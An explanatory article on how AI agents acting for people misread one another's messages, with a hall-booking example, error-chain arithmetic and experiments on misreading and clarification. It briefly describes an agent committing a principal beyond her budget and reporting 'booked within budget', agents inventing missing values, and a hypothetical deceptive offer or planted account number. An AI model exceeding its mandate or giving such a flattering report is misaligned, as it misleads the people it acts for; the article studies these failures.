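# Misunderstandings and unnoticed errors between AI agents that act for people

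## Agents that act for people by exchanging messages

AI agents now book rooms, buy goods, negotiate prices and pass work to one another on behalf of people, and they do much of this by sending messages in ordinary language. As with human assistants, the receiver can understand a phrase differently from the sender, or a condition can be left out when one agent passes the job to the next. These errors can happen without anyone lying or any program crashing, so the person who gave the original instructions may not learn until the bill arrives that an agent has committed them to terms they never wanted.

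### Who acts for whom

An agent is a language model that takes actions towards a goal someone has given it. The actions may be messages, purchases or tool calls, which are requests to other software such as a calendar or a payment service. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the usual build as a language model plus software that gives it tools, memory and a way to communicate. They caution that when they write that an agent "plans", they mean that its output would count as planning if a person had produced it, and they claim nothing about the underlying mechanism. The same caution applies to words such as "understand" and "mean".

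Users hand over more to an agent than to a chatbot. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts copilots, which produce content on request, with autopilots, which take actions to reach a goal. Its opening example is Operator, an agent OpenAI released in January 2025, which typed and clicked through web pages to order groceries or book flights. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, says that users delegate "outcomes, not just clicks", often with a limit such as a maximum price.

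An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The mandate is what the principal has authorised: the goal, the limits and the matters that need approval. The counterparty is the other side of a negotiation or transaction, or the agent that represents it. A handoff is a message in which one agent passes a task, a result or evidence to another. A delegation chain is the series of handoffs from the principal to the agent that finally acts.

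Several of these words come from the law of agency and apply only loosely to software. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that an AI system cannot be an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of American common law on the subject, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, though it adds the words "at present" and some scholars disagree. It can also be unclear who the principal is. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that the company that trains a model, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds a product on it and the user all steer what it does. On the paper's analysis, a traveller who tells an airline's own booking agent to find a flight under $300 is at best the third party, though the traveller may feel like the principal. For tracing misunderstandings, it is usually enough to ask whose goal the agent was supposed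 to pursue and whose limits it was supposed to respect.

The law offers more guidance on delegation, because it has long dealt with agents who appoint other agents. A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if the principal has given the agent reason to believe they consent, or in an emergency when the agent cannot reach them. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. AutoGPT, an early AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4, could already create its own subagents. Kolt asks whether such a subagent should disclose facts only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human principal, and existing law does not fully settle this. The answer affects who learns of an error that occurs after several handoffs.

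Much of the guidance on such systems assumes that a single organisation runs all the agents. Reid and colleagues consider only this case, where, for instance, a personnel agent tells an IT agent to open an account for a new employee and a finance agent to set up their pay. The organisation configures all the agents and can make them share rules and terms. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent usually have no common owner, and neither necessarily sees the other's instructions.

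### Ordinary language and the formal languages before it

Researchers in the 1990s also wanted software agents to talk to one another, and designed languages for this. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) describes the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, in which every message starts with a type that marks it as, for example, a question, an assertion or a command. Other fields can name the receiver, the language of the content and the ontology, which is the agreed vocabulary that sets what the terms refer to. One example is a query about the price of IBM shares. A sender uses the type "ask-one" to request a single answer and "ask-all" to request all of them.

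The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, developed a language of the same family, FIPA-ACL. In its library of message types, FIPA (2000) set out for each type what must hold before an agent sends it and what the sending should bring about. Take "inform", by which agent i tells agent j that a statement φ is true:

Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

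Intended effect: Bⱼφ

B stands for belief. Agent i must believe φ, and must not believe that j already has a firm (Bif) or tentative (Uif) view on whether φ is true. The aim is for j to come to believe φ.

The message types for bargaining build on "inform". An agent that proposes informs the other side that it will do something once the other side wants it done and a stated condition holds. An agent that accepts informs the proposer that it does want the thing done, and may add a condition. For example, it can accept an offer to meet "anytime on Tuesday" and specify eleven o'clock. In the specification's market example, one agent calls for proposals to sell 50 boxes of plums at a price below 10, and another replies with a proposal at $5. An agent sends "failure" to report that it attempted an action and did not complete it, and "not-understood" to report that it could not make sense of a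 message and has done nothing as a result of it. Apart from what agent management required, "not-understood" was the only type in the library that every compliant agent had to support. FIPA (2002) made the library a standard.

A program could check all of this. In FIPA-ACL, a buying agent has to specify whether its message is an acceptance, a counter-offer or a remark about the budget, whereas if it writes "500 works" in plain English, the seller has to judge which of these it is.

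The formal languages specified much less about the content of messages. KQML software ignored the content except to find where it began and ended, and Finin and colleagues noted that agents would still need a shared ontology, or vocabulary, to interpret it. They expected many such vocabularies to develop and doubted that there would ever be a single one. Two agents could therefore exchange a correctly formed proposal and acceptance while attaching different meanings to the word "price". The "not-understood" message does not help in that case, because an agent sends it only when it notices that it has not understood. A receiver also cannot check whether the sender holds the beliefs that the definition of "inform" requires. FIPA left the receiver to decide whether to believe a message based on its trust in the sender.

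Language models let agents communicate without an agreed format. Two agents that have never met can start talking because both can process English or another natural language, and they can raise points that the designer of a form did not foresee. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) write in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* that natural language also makes interfaces simpler to design and lets people read the exchange, find faults in it and step in. They describe it as the default medium in AutoGen, CrewAI and other general-purpose toolkits for building groups of agents.

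Zhou and colleagues also think it is a mistake for agents to exchange messages in natural language. They argue that several different internal states of a model, which are long lists of numbers, can typically produce the same sentence, so a receiver cannot be certain which state produced it. They conclude that the field should consider training models for structured exchange from the start. The premise seems right, but it doesn't fully support their conclusion. Any short message leaves out most of what its writer had in mind, whether the writer is a person or a KQML program, and in a purchase this matters only if the missing part bears on the deal. They don't estimate how often it does. A private code between models would also prevent human overseers from reading the messages as they are exchanged, and being able to do so is one of the better reasons for using natural language.

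The serious drawback for a buyer is that ordinary language has no fixed meaning that a program can check. A program can verify that an amount is a number below 500, but it has no comparable test for whether "everything included" covers the cleaning.

Current systems therefore mix natural language and structured data. A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol for messages between agents, and MCP (Model Context Protocol) connects a model to outside tools and data. Zhou and colleagues describe such protocols as wrapping language in structured message formats and callable functions, while the substance still travels as language. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes a similar division, with natural language for emails and chats and structured data for payments, bookings and support tickets. Systems are divided this way because a payment service needs the amount, currency and account in fixed places, but nobody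 can draw up a field for every question that may arise about a hall. At some point, though, an agent has to turn a sentence into a number in a field, and a format check will accept any valid number, including one that the writer of the sentence never meant.

### A hall for next Friday

Suppose a principal writes to her buying agent that she needs a hall "next Friday, up to 500, everything included". She means the Friday of next week and a total of at most 500 euros, including chairs and cleaning. The buying agent contacts a hall, whose own agent offers the date at "500 plus the usual charges". This hall adds 120 euros in cleaning and service fees to every booking, so the offer comes to 620 euros. The buying agent accepts and asks a third agent to "settle the hall's invoice". This payment agent pays 620 euros and answers "paid". The buying agent then tells the principal "booked within budget".

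Although nothing in the exchange looks wrong, an error can enter in four places: the principal's instruction, the messages between agents, the action, and the report back.

The principal's instruction can be ambiguous before any agent acts on it. "Next Friday" can mean either of two dates, and "up to 500" could be read as a number of guests. An agent that books a room for 500 people on that reading has followed the words but may not have done what the principal wanted. Human agents face the same difficulty. The Restatement, as Kolt presents it, requires them to interpret what the principal says, to infer reasonably what she wants and, in some circumstances, to go back and ask. It also recognises that an agent may depart from its instructions because it reads them from a different perspective. Asking takes up the principal's time, and if she has to answer ten questions about a hall, she could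 have booked it herself. An agent therefore has to judge which doubts are worth raising with her, and it may ask too much or too little.

The hall's agent uses "the usual charges" to mean charges on the hall's price list, which the buying agent has never seen. Suppose the buying agent takes the phrase to mean items that the 500 euros already covers. This is an interpretation failure, in which the receiver takes a message to ask for or state something other than what the sender meant. The hall's agent then reads "agreed" as consent to 620 euros. The result is a limit violation, an agreement to terms outside the mandate, although the terms as the buying agent understood them were within it. Declared message types would not have caught this, because the agents did exchange a proposal and an acceptance in the right order.

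The handoff to the payment agent fails differently, because "Settle the hall's invoice" passes on the task but omits the limit. The payment agent could easily have compared 620 with 500, but it received only one of the two numbers. Reid and colleagues list both misinterpretation and loss of information among the communication failures between agents, and both can occur again at every further handoff.

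An action can also go wrong when every message has been understood as intended. If the payment agent understands that it should pay one invoice, but receives no confirmation from the bank and pays a second time, that is an execution failure, in which the receiver understands the message but carries out the task wrongly. Clearer wording would have prevented the misreading about charges, but not the double payment. Mistakes also start to cost money once an agent acts. Until the buying agent agrees, one more question can correct a misunderstanding. Afterwards, the hall may have turned another customer away, and *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that agents lead third parties to rely on them when they issue confirmations and place holds.

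The buying agent reports "Booked within budget" because that is how it understood the deal, and the payment agent's "paid" gave it no reason to reconsider. The principal has little else to go on. Kolt describes this as information asymmetry: the agent has information that the principal lacks, and she may struggle, even afterwards, to tell whether it did the job properly. The law requires a human agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on material facts that the agent knows or should know. It is unclear how to apply that duty to AI agents, because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what such a system "knows". A report can introduce a new error, for example by giving the wrong date for a correct booking. Here it repeats the earlier misreading as good news, and the run ends as a silent failure, meaning that it continued without any error signal and produced a wrong result. "Booked,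 620 euros paid" would have been just as short, and the principal would have seen the problem at once.

All of this is honest error if the hall's agent writes "the usual charges" because the hall describes its fees that way. If the agent chose the phrase so that the buyer would overlook 120 euros, it would be deceiving the buyer. In an attack, someone plants or alters a message to make an agent act against its principal's interests, as when a stranger puts a false account number in the invoice.

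## How a message is misread and how errors add up

### From the intended task to the action

A sender has a task in mind and writes a message, and the receiver has to work out the task from the message before it can act. Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, write this as a chain:

z* → m → Z_R → A_R

Here z* is the task the sender intends, m is the message, Z_R is the task that receiver R reconstructs from it, and A_R is the action R then takes. Several descriptions can amount to the same task, so Yang and colleagues compare Z_R with Z*, the set of all descriptions equivalent to z*. They then record two outcomes separately:

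Yᴵ = 1 if Z_R is outside Z*, otherwise 0

Yᴬ = 1 if the action scores below a pass mark, otherwise 0

An interpretation failure is any case in which the agent misreads the message (Yᴵ = 1). An execution failure is a case in which the agent reads the message correctly (Yᴵ = 0) but takes the wrong action (Yᴬ = 1), as when the payment agent pays the same invoice twice.

A misread message can also lead to an acceptable result. Suppose the buying agent takes "up to 500" as a number of guests and looks for a hall that holds 500 people. It finds one that is free on the right Friday and happens to cost 450 euros with chairs and cleaning. The principal is content, although the agent never knew that she had a budget. Here Yᴵ = 1 and Yᴬ = 0. Given the same instruction next month, the agent might book a hall for 900 euros. Counting only bad bookings therefore undercounts misreadings, and may do so by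 a lot. In tests by Yang and colleagues, about a third of misread messages still led to an answer that passed.

They define the risk of misreading as the probability that Yᴵ = 1 given the message, the intended task, what the sender can see and the particular receiver. Because the risk depends on the receiver, a message has no single misreading rate. A phrase that works with one model may fail with another, and a buying agent contacting a hall for the first time usually can't tell which model will read its message.

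The definition also compares each reading of a message only with what its immediate sender meant, so a chain can look faultless even when the principal would disagree. For instance, the payment agent read "settle the hall's invoice" as the buying agent meant it, but the message left out the limit. To find that error, one has to compare the last action with the principal's mandate, because checking each message against the one before it would miss the error.

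### Where misreadings come from

Some words have two ordinary meanings that both fit the sentence. Yang and colleagues give the example of a hospital system in which one model sends another the message "prioritise urgent cases". One receiver could put the patients with the most severe symptoms first, while another could start with those whose treatment is most time-sensitive.

In other cases the instruction is clear but leaves out a requirement. A principal who asks for a hall for sixty people may not mention that one guest uses a wheelchair, because everyone she normally deals with knows it. The agent then books a room up a flight of stairs. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent errors, lists incomplete goals separately from ambiguous content. An agent may notice an ambiguous word by reading the instruction more carefully, but rereading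 won't reveal a requirement that was left out.

A message can also refer to something that only the sender can see. Reid and colleagues give the example "set the counter", which doesn't specify the counter or the value. They warn that a language model may invent the missing details where a person would probably ask. Nothing in the later messages then marks the invented value as a guess.

Summaries can remove conditions. "At most 500 unless I approve more" can become "500, more with approval" in an agent's notes and "budget around 500, some flexibility" in the next handoff. Each shortening is plausible, but the final version lets the receiver exceed 500 without the approval the principal required. Lin and colleagues report that the summaries agents write to memory may omit or distort crucial details. Negative instructions seem especially easy to misread. Reid and colleagues cite xAI's chatbot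 Grok, which was instructed not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It appeared to treat this as an order to be politically incorrect.

Finally, two agents can make different default assumptions about a word that neither finds ambiguous. In a scenario from Reid and colleagues, an agent that manages a power grid tells an agent that writes public announcements that "Substation 7 is now stable". The grid agent means that the substation is within its technical limits, though still too fragile for a full load. The announcement agent takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to use power as normal. They all switch their appliances on, and the substation fails again. The phrase "the usual charges" in the hall's offer causes the same kind of misunderstanding. This kind is probably the hardest to prevent by telling agents to ask when in doubt, because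 both agents are sure they understand the word.

### Common ground

People run into all of these problems and mostly cope. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) explain how, mainly through the idea of common ground, which is what both parties to a conversation know and know that they both know. The speakers build it up as they go, through a process called grounding.

In a recorded conversation that Clark and Brennan analyze, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". By their account, Alan had only presented his question when he finished the sentence. His contribution was complete once Barbara had given him evidence that she understood, which they call the acceptance phase. Understanding is never perfect, so speakers aim for a mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient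 for current purposes". That criterion is higher for a bank account number than for gossip.

Clark and Brennan argue that people ordinarily look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as a nod, a fitting reply or a repetition, rather than assuming so unless they notice signs of trouble. In calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the number back word for word more than 70% of the time. In another recorded exchange, a man gives his address as forty-nine Skipton Place, the listener says "forty-one", and the man corrects it at once. In a read-back like this, the receiver restates what it understood so that the sender can correct it before anyone acts on it.

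The agents in the hall example exchange replies that fit, but this is poor evidence that they mean the same price, because "Agreed" is as natural an answer to an offer of 500 euros as to one of 620. If the buying agent had written "Agreed: 500 euros in total, cleaning included", the hall's agent could have corrected it in the next message. An agent that guesses what a message means skips the acceptance phase. Its guess may well be right, but the sender has no chance to check it.

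Clark and Brennan note that email lets people reread and revise messages but lacks the nods, interruptions and precise timing that make grounding easy in speech. Agents that exchange text are in much the same position, but unlike people they can send another message in seconds with little computing. That is a reason for them to ask more questions, up to a point. Yang and colleagues warn that if every agent in a large network asks for clarification by default, the questions will flood the network. Their rule, written for a sender that wants to learn more about its receiver, is to ask only when the expected improvement in the next decision outweighs the burden of asking. The same reasoning works for a receiver. If the buying agent thinks there is a 30% chance of 120 euros in additional charges, accepting without asking has an expected cost of 36 euros, far more than the price of one message.

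*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which language models were 77.5% less likely than people to include grounding acts, such as clarifying questions, and often presumed common ground instead. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes the same tendency but appears to rely on the same comparison, and models from 2024 are now old.

In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a related failure. They tested whether personal assistants can tell an arrangement the user agreed to from one the assistant only suggested. In one scenario, an assistant offers to decline all future cold sales pitches without consulting the user, who either accepts or moves on without answering. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user accepted the offer, and otherwise ask the user. The researchers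 ran pairs of versions like these on four lightweight models with several memory systems. The best combination handled both versions correctly in 23% of pairs. Even with access to the complete conversation history, no model exceeded 14%.

An assistant that always asks also gets zero on this measure, so a separate count isolates the dangerous error, in which the assistant acts on a proposal that the user ignored. For one model and memory system, the rate of this error rose from 26% to 53% when the researchers added the text of the assistant's proposals to its memory without recording how the user had responded. An assistant can thus treat its own suggestion as part of what the user authorized. When the researchers also recorded whether the user had accepted, the same model's score on the pairs rose from 9% with the proposal text alone to 34%, which is still low.

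Even if an assistant asked more questions, people would still need to check the result. *Is That Clear?* points out that grounding establishes understanding, but the result can still be wrong. It suggests that people who have answered an assistant's questions may feel understood and put less effort into checking.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a task passes through n handoffs, and each receiver misreads its message with probability q. Each receiver then reads correctly with probability 1 − q. If the handoffs are independent of one another, all n receivers read correctly with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one misreading is therefore

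1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 4% and n = 5, this gives 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18.5%. At 17 handoffs, the chance passes one half. The 4% is only an illustration, though it is close to the average that Yang and colleagues measured on short questions.

Now suppose that somebody catches and corrects each misreading with probability d before the receiver acts on it. A handoff leaves an uncaught misreading with probability q(1 − d), so the chance of at least one in the chain is

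1 − (1 − q(1 − d))ⁿ

If checks catch half of the misreadings (d = 50%), this is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Clearer messages that halved q would give the same result.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the first formula for chains of agents under attack, but its conditions also apply to unintentional errors. The errors must be independent, every agent must have the same error rate, and a single error must be enough to spoil the result. The paper calls the formula a coarse upper bound under these conditions, not a universal law. All three conditions are doubtful for agents that buy things.

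Misreadings are not independent when several agents run on the same model, so the first formula overestimates the chance of at least one misreading. If all five receivers tend to misread the same phrases, their errors cluster in the same runs. In the extreme case, either all five misread or none does, and the chance of at least one misreading is 4%, the same as for a single handoff.

Agents that check each other's work can miss the same errors when they share a base model. Reid and colleagues describe a fraud-detection system with five agents built on one base model. Fraudsters find wording that the model misclassifies, all five agents miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Agents that run on different models are safer, but Reid and colleagues note that even these may share training data and methods.

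Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, express this as a formula. In the notation used above, a checker that would catch a share d of errors if it failed independently of the agent it checks catches only d(1 − ρ), where ρ measures how far the two fail for the same reasons. If d is 50% and ρ is 60%, the checker catches only 20% of errors. The formula is a modelling assumption, and Anchan and Sen didn't measure ρ for any real pair of agents. The table uses q = 4% throughout.

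| Handoffs | No checks | Independent checks catch 50% | The same checks with ρ = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 18.5% | 9.6% | 15.0% |
| 10 | 33.5% | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| 20 | 55.8% | 33.2% | 47.8% |

Some designs rely on errors being independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) takes a majority vote among separate calls to one model and assumes that their errors are statistically independent if each call uses a different random seed. Under that assumption, if three calls each err 4% of the time, the majority errs only about 0.5% of the time. But a new seed affects only which words the model samples, so all the calls still share what the model learned about the phrase "the usual charges". Voting should therefore help with random slips but do little about misreadings that come from a shared convention, where the error rate would stay near 4%. The paper also considers what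 happens when the assumption is relaxed.

The formulas also ignore repair at later steps. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three things that can happen when an agent receives another's output: it passes an error on, corrects an error, or overrides an answer that was right. A small extension of the arithmetic covers all three. Let eₖ be the chance that the task is wrong after k handoffs, and let r be the chance that a receiver repairs a wrong one. Then

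eₖ₊₁ = eₖ(1 − r) + (1 − eₖ)q

and, if the task starts out right,

eₙ = q/(q + r) × [1 − (1 − q − r)ⁿ]

When r = 0, this reduces to the first formula. With q = 4% and r = 25%, the chance of a wrong task is 11.3% after five handoffs and never exceeds 13.8%, however long the chain becomes. Even a modest ability to repair errors therefore greatly reduces the risk in long chains.

It is unclear whether r is that high. A receiver can repair an error only if it has something to compare the message with, and the payment agent in the hall example had never seen the limit. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that 72% of the failed runs they examined contained contrary evidence, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. They examined only failed runs, so their figures don't show how often agents repair errors in general. The repair must also come in time, since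 an agent that notices the additional 120 euros after the payment is too late to stop it.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, note that agents may amplify an error, weaken it or correct it. Reid and colleagues describe a scenario of amplification in which a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units at rush prices, a planning agent books overtime, and a logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses. The three later agents understand their messages perfectly, so the formulas would count only one error, the same as for a wrong room number. *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks at handoffs, calls multiplying success rates "useful only as intuition" because later agents treat an early mistake as fact and build on it.

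Splitting a long task among several agents can reduce errors, because models tend to make more errors as their record of earlier steps grows. Anchan and Sen illustrate this with a ledger reconciled one transaction at a time, using numbers they chose to be plausible. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions, while the failure rate of a single agent that carries the whole history rises to 5% by the twenty-second transaction and 19% by the hundredth. If a handoff to a fresh agent loses something about 2% of the time, splitting a long ledger is clearly worthwhile. When they tested one model on a real task of this kind, splitting gave better results at all three lengths they tried, from 20 steps to 100. A hall booking is much shorter, so a handoff there needs some other benefit to justify it, such as keeping the bank details away from the agent that negotiates.

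### Is ordinary language the wrong medium?

Zhou and colleagues argue against natural language between agents because many different internal states can produce the same sentence. They also claim that the resulting errors accumulate. In their notation, agent A has an internal state h and sends the sentence f(h). Agent B reconstructs a state ĥ from the sentence, and ĥ almost never equals h. They add up the squared differences over all messages and conclude that the total can't fall to zero as long as agents communicate in natural language.

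The conclusion follows from their definitions, but it has less bearing on misreading than it seems to. A sum of squared differences grows with every imperfect message, even if all the differences are harmless. More importantly, B only needs to reach a task in the set Z* of Yang and colleagues, not recover A's state. Zhou and colleagues also treat each message as a one-way transmission. Grounding exists because single transmissions are unreliable, and a read-back can correct the price without making any two internal states equal.

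A more modest version of the argument is much stronger. Lin and colleagues observe that natural-language messages often introduce ambiguity and that structured formats such as JSON, which puts each value under a named field, can reduce it. Yang and colleagues call a handoff in natural language less stable than a typed interface, which accepts only inputs of a specified kind. If the hall's agent had been required to fill in a field for the total price including all charges, it would have written 620, and a simple comparison with the limit would have stopped the booking.

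However, a format can hold only what its designer foresaw. Suppose the hall offers to refund half the price if the heating fails, unless it can move the party to the smaller room and the guests agree. The format would need fields for heating, substitute rooms and the guests' consent. Designers usually handle such cases by adding a free-text field, which brings back the ambiguity. Both sides must also define the fields in the same way, the problem that KQML left unsolved. Even Zhou and colleagues would keep ordinary language for the people who debug a system, and they leave open how to combine it with a structured code between machines.

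So the case for abandoning ordinary language looks weak, at least for deals between agents with different owners, but there is a good case for putting a few terms in fields. Price, currency, date and cancellation deadline come up in nearly every booking and have values that a program can compare. The hall's agent is better placed to fill in the total because it has the price list. The buying agent would enter 500, because that is how it understood the offer.

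## Experiments on whether the receiving agent understands the message

An experiment can count interpretation failures separately from execution failures only if it establishes how the receiver interpreted the message, regardless of how well it then did the task. Yang and colleagues did this with thousands of messages in September 2026. In their experiments, the sender sent one message and the receiver could not ask what it meant. Other researchers have studied whether models ask for clarification when a message is unclear.

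### A multiple-choice test of understanding

The messages were factual questions from six public collections, of the kind a database of facts can answer. Yang and colleagues put every question into the same short template so all receivers saw identical text. They then asked the receiver which of three options matched the message: the intended task, a similar but different task, or "none of these". For a question about an Italian fashion designer, the intended task might be to name the designer, and the similar one to give the category the designer belongs to.

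Each receiver took this test six times per message, with new wording and a new order of options each time. The misreading rate is the share of wrong choices, including "none of these". In a separate call, the receiver answered the question itself without seeing the options, and a program checked whether the reply contained an accepted answer.

The receivers were five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Qwen3.6 35B, Gemma 4 26B, Mistral Small 3.2, gpt-oss-20b and Nemotron-3 Nano 30B. They had no tools and no special instructions. The table shows how often each model chose a wrong option on the 6,629 test messages.

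| Receiver | All tests | Intended task listed first or second | Intended task listed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 1.74% | 1.45% | 2.33% |
| Gemma 4 | 2.22% | 2.04% | 2.57% |
| gpt-oss | 2.33% | 2.68% | 1.63% |
| Mistral Small | 5.16% | 5.50% | 4.45% |
| Nemotron-3 | 10.72% | 3.83% | 24.49% |

The receivers' misreading rates on the same messages ranged from 1.7% to 10.7% and averaged 4.4%. Within each collection of questions, the worst receiver misread 4 to 13 times as often as the best. Nemotron was the worst on all six collections. Qwen was the best on four, and gpt-oss and Mistral were each the best on one, although Mistral was the second worst overall.

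The last column explains most of Nemotron's result. Nemotron chose wrongly about a quarter of the time when the intended task was last in the list, compared with 3% to 5% when it was first or second. The message is the same wherever the right option appears, so most of these errors must come from the way Nemotron handles multiple-choice lists. Without the tests that put the intended task last, Mistral has the highest error rate, 3.8 times that of Qwen. The ratio is between 1.7 and 2.6 on four of the six collections, and 6.6 and 14.3 on the other two. The receivers seem to differ, but by less than the overall figures suggest. A sender that switched from Qwen to Mistral could expect about four more misreadings per hundred messages of this kind.

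### Misread questions with right answers

The receivers gave a wrong answer in 59.5% of cases, mostly because they didn't know the fact. In about 95% of the wrong answers, the receiver had identified the task correctly. Judging these models' understanding by their answers would therefore mainly measure their general knowledge.

The opposite combination, a misread message with a passing answer, is rarer and harder to explain. The receiver gave a passing answer in 32% of the misreadings, yet a receiver that really interpreted the question as a request for a category would seldom answer with the designer's name. On the FreebaseQA collection, 72% of the misread questions got a passing answer, compared with 76% of all questions. On five of the six collections, a misreading changed the rate of wrong answers by at most five percentage points.

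One possible explanation is that the receiver misunderstood the options in the multiple-choice call but read the question correctly when answering it. The two calls are independent, so the model may have read the message differently in each. Another is that the answer check was lenient, since it accepted any reply that contained the expected name. Testing with deliberately clear or confusing messages would help to explain the result, but Yang and colleagues leave this for future work. Until then, the 32% is a poor guide to how often misreading an instruction to buy something would be harmless.

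Fixed options can also hide misreadings, because a receiver may recognise the intended task in a list even if it would never have thought of it unaided. The test covers only confusion about what kind of answer the sender wants. None of the messages was an offer, a deadline or a spending limit, and none depended on anything the two sides had said before. A hall's offer may contain five terms, and the receiver could misread any of them. The 4.4% is evidence that current models sometimes misread even short, plain questions, but it does not measure the error rate of a negotiation.

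### Can anyone tell beforehand which messages will fail?

Yang and colleagues trained a small network to predict misreadings from the message text, the original question and the receiver's identity. The network scored 0.73 on how often it gave a misread message a higher risk than a correctly read one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It ranked the messages for any one receiver just as well without the receiver's identity. Identity mainly helped it get the overall level of risk right, and much of that advantage came from learning that Nemotron does badly when the right option is last.

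The researchers also tried the more obvious method of asking another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, whether each message could be read in materially different ways. This did much worse, scoring 0.55. When the judge also saw the intended task and had to say whether the message expressed it faithfully, it scored 0.50, which is no better than chance. A sender that asks a second model whether its message is clear may therefore get little warning of a misunderstanding. The result isn't quite as bad as it looks, though, because some errors arose from the order of the options, and no judge could have detected those from the message.

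### Better wording

The next experiment tried to prevent misreadings by rewriting the messages. Yang and colleagues used 600 training questions to estimate how eight features of the wording affect each receiver, including question length, pronoun use and whether the message states the desired output. DeepSeek V4 Flash then wrote four new versions of each of 1,579 other questions, with instructions to remove the riskiest features. A separate call rejected versions that changed the task, and a statistical model chose whether to send one of the remaining versions or the original.

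Guided rewrites reduced misreading from 4.16% to 2.31%. A plain request to make the message clearer reduced it only to 3.85%, and slightly increased misreading by three of the five receivers. The difference lay almost entirely in whether the rewrite stated the required output. Of the guided rewrites, 97% kept the question and added a line such as "Give the name of the Italian fashion designer", while 95% of the plain rewrites left the output unstated.

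This repair suits the test unusually well, because the wrong option was typically a task that called for a different kind of answer, and the added line directly rules out such tasks. More than half of the average improvement came from Nemotron, which fell from 8.7% to 3.8%, while Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma each improved by less than 0.7 points. The share of wrong answers fell only from 59.3% to 58.3%. In a purchase, the equivalent would be to end an enquiry with "State the total price including all charges", but these figures don't show how much that would help.

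An earlier version of the rewriting instructions increased errors for one model, gpt-oss. It led the rewriter to copy words such as "kind" and "attribute" from the task description into the message, which happened in 40% of messages for questions about a value. Gpt-oss took these words literally and chose the wrong task 2.65 points more often than with the original wording. An explanation that seems helpful to the sender can thus cause a new misreading, at least with some receivers.

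The sender hardly needed to know which model it was writing to, because all five receivers did best when the message stated the output. When the sender treated the five as equally likely, only 2 of 7,895 choices of message changed. This would help a buying agent that contacts a hall for the first time, if it also holds for messages about prices and conditions.

### Questions about the receiver

A sender could also find out more about the receiver before it chooses its wording. In the last experiment, Yang and colleagues let the sender put one test question with a known answer to the receiver. Success or failure then changed the sender's estimate of which of the five models it was dealing with. Their rule that a question must be worth more than it costs then becomes

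V₀ − V_q − c > 0

Here V₀ is the expected risk of misreading if the sender chooses the best wording now, V_q is the average risk if it chooses after hearing the reply, and c is the penalty for asking, set at 0.001. If the same wording is best whatever the reply, V₀ equals V_q and asking does not reduce the risk, however much the reply reveals about the receiver.

The sender asked a question in 18.2% of cases, and misreading fell from 3.84% to 3.79%, or about 400 questions for every misreading avoided. Knowing the receiver's identity for certain would have lowered the rate only to 3.77%. For half of the messages, the same wording was best for all five models, so knowing the receiver could not help. The share of correct answers stayed the same, and in a repetition with 2,400 new questions the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

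The result counts against quizzing an unknown counterparty about general knowledge, but it doesn't show whether clarification helps. The sender used its questions to work out which model the receiver was and never asked how the receiver had understood its message, and the receiver couldn't ask anything.

### Models that notice a problem and don't ask

An agent that receives an unclear message has to notice the problem before it can ask about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tests these two abilities separately. In one part of the experiment, models had to say whether a question was ambiguous and, if so, in what way. In another, they received the question as they would from a user. The models could recognise ambiguity when asked to look for it, but when they just had to respond, they rarely asked for clarification or said that something was missing.

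When the models also received retrieved documents, their answers became considerably more accurate, but they became less likely to ask a question, whether or not the original question was ambiguous. A buying agent that has just read a hall's website is in a similar position. The website may help with most of the booking without explaining what "the usual charges" are, yet the agent is less inclined to ask.

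Agents that use tools may also invent information, because a tool requires a value in every compulsory field. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments on clarification, reports that agents in a test called Noisy-ToolBench tended to make up missing values instead of asking for them. In a hypothetical case from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a contractor tells a company chatbot that they need to fly to Sydney for a conference, and the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. Once the agent has filled in the departure airport, the form does not show that the contractor never supplied it.

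*AgentAbstain* also reports that ten models asked too few questions in another test, ClarifyMT-Bench, and that this tendency grew stronger as the conversation went on. One explanation, from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), is that developers train models mainly to answer questions and much less to judge when an answer would be premature. That seems plausible for a chatbot whose user can correct it, but, as the paper notes, an agent's early action on a vague instruction may be irreversible.

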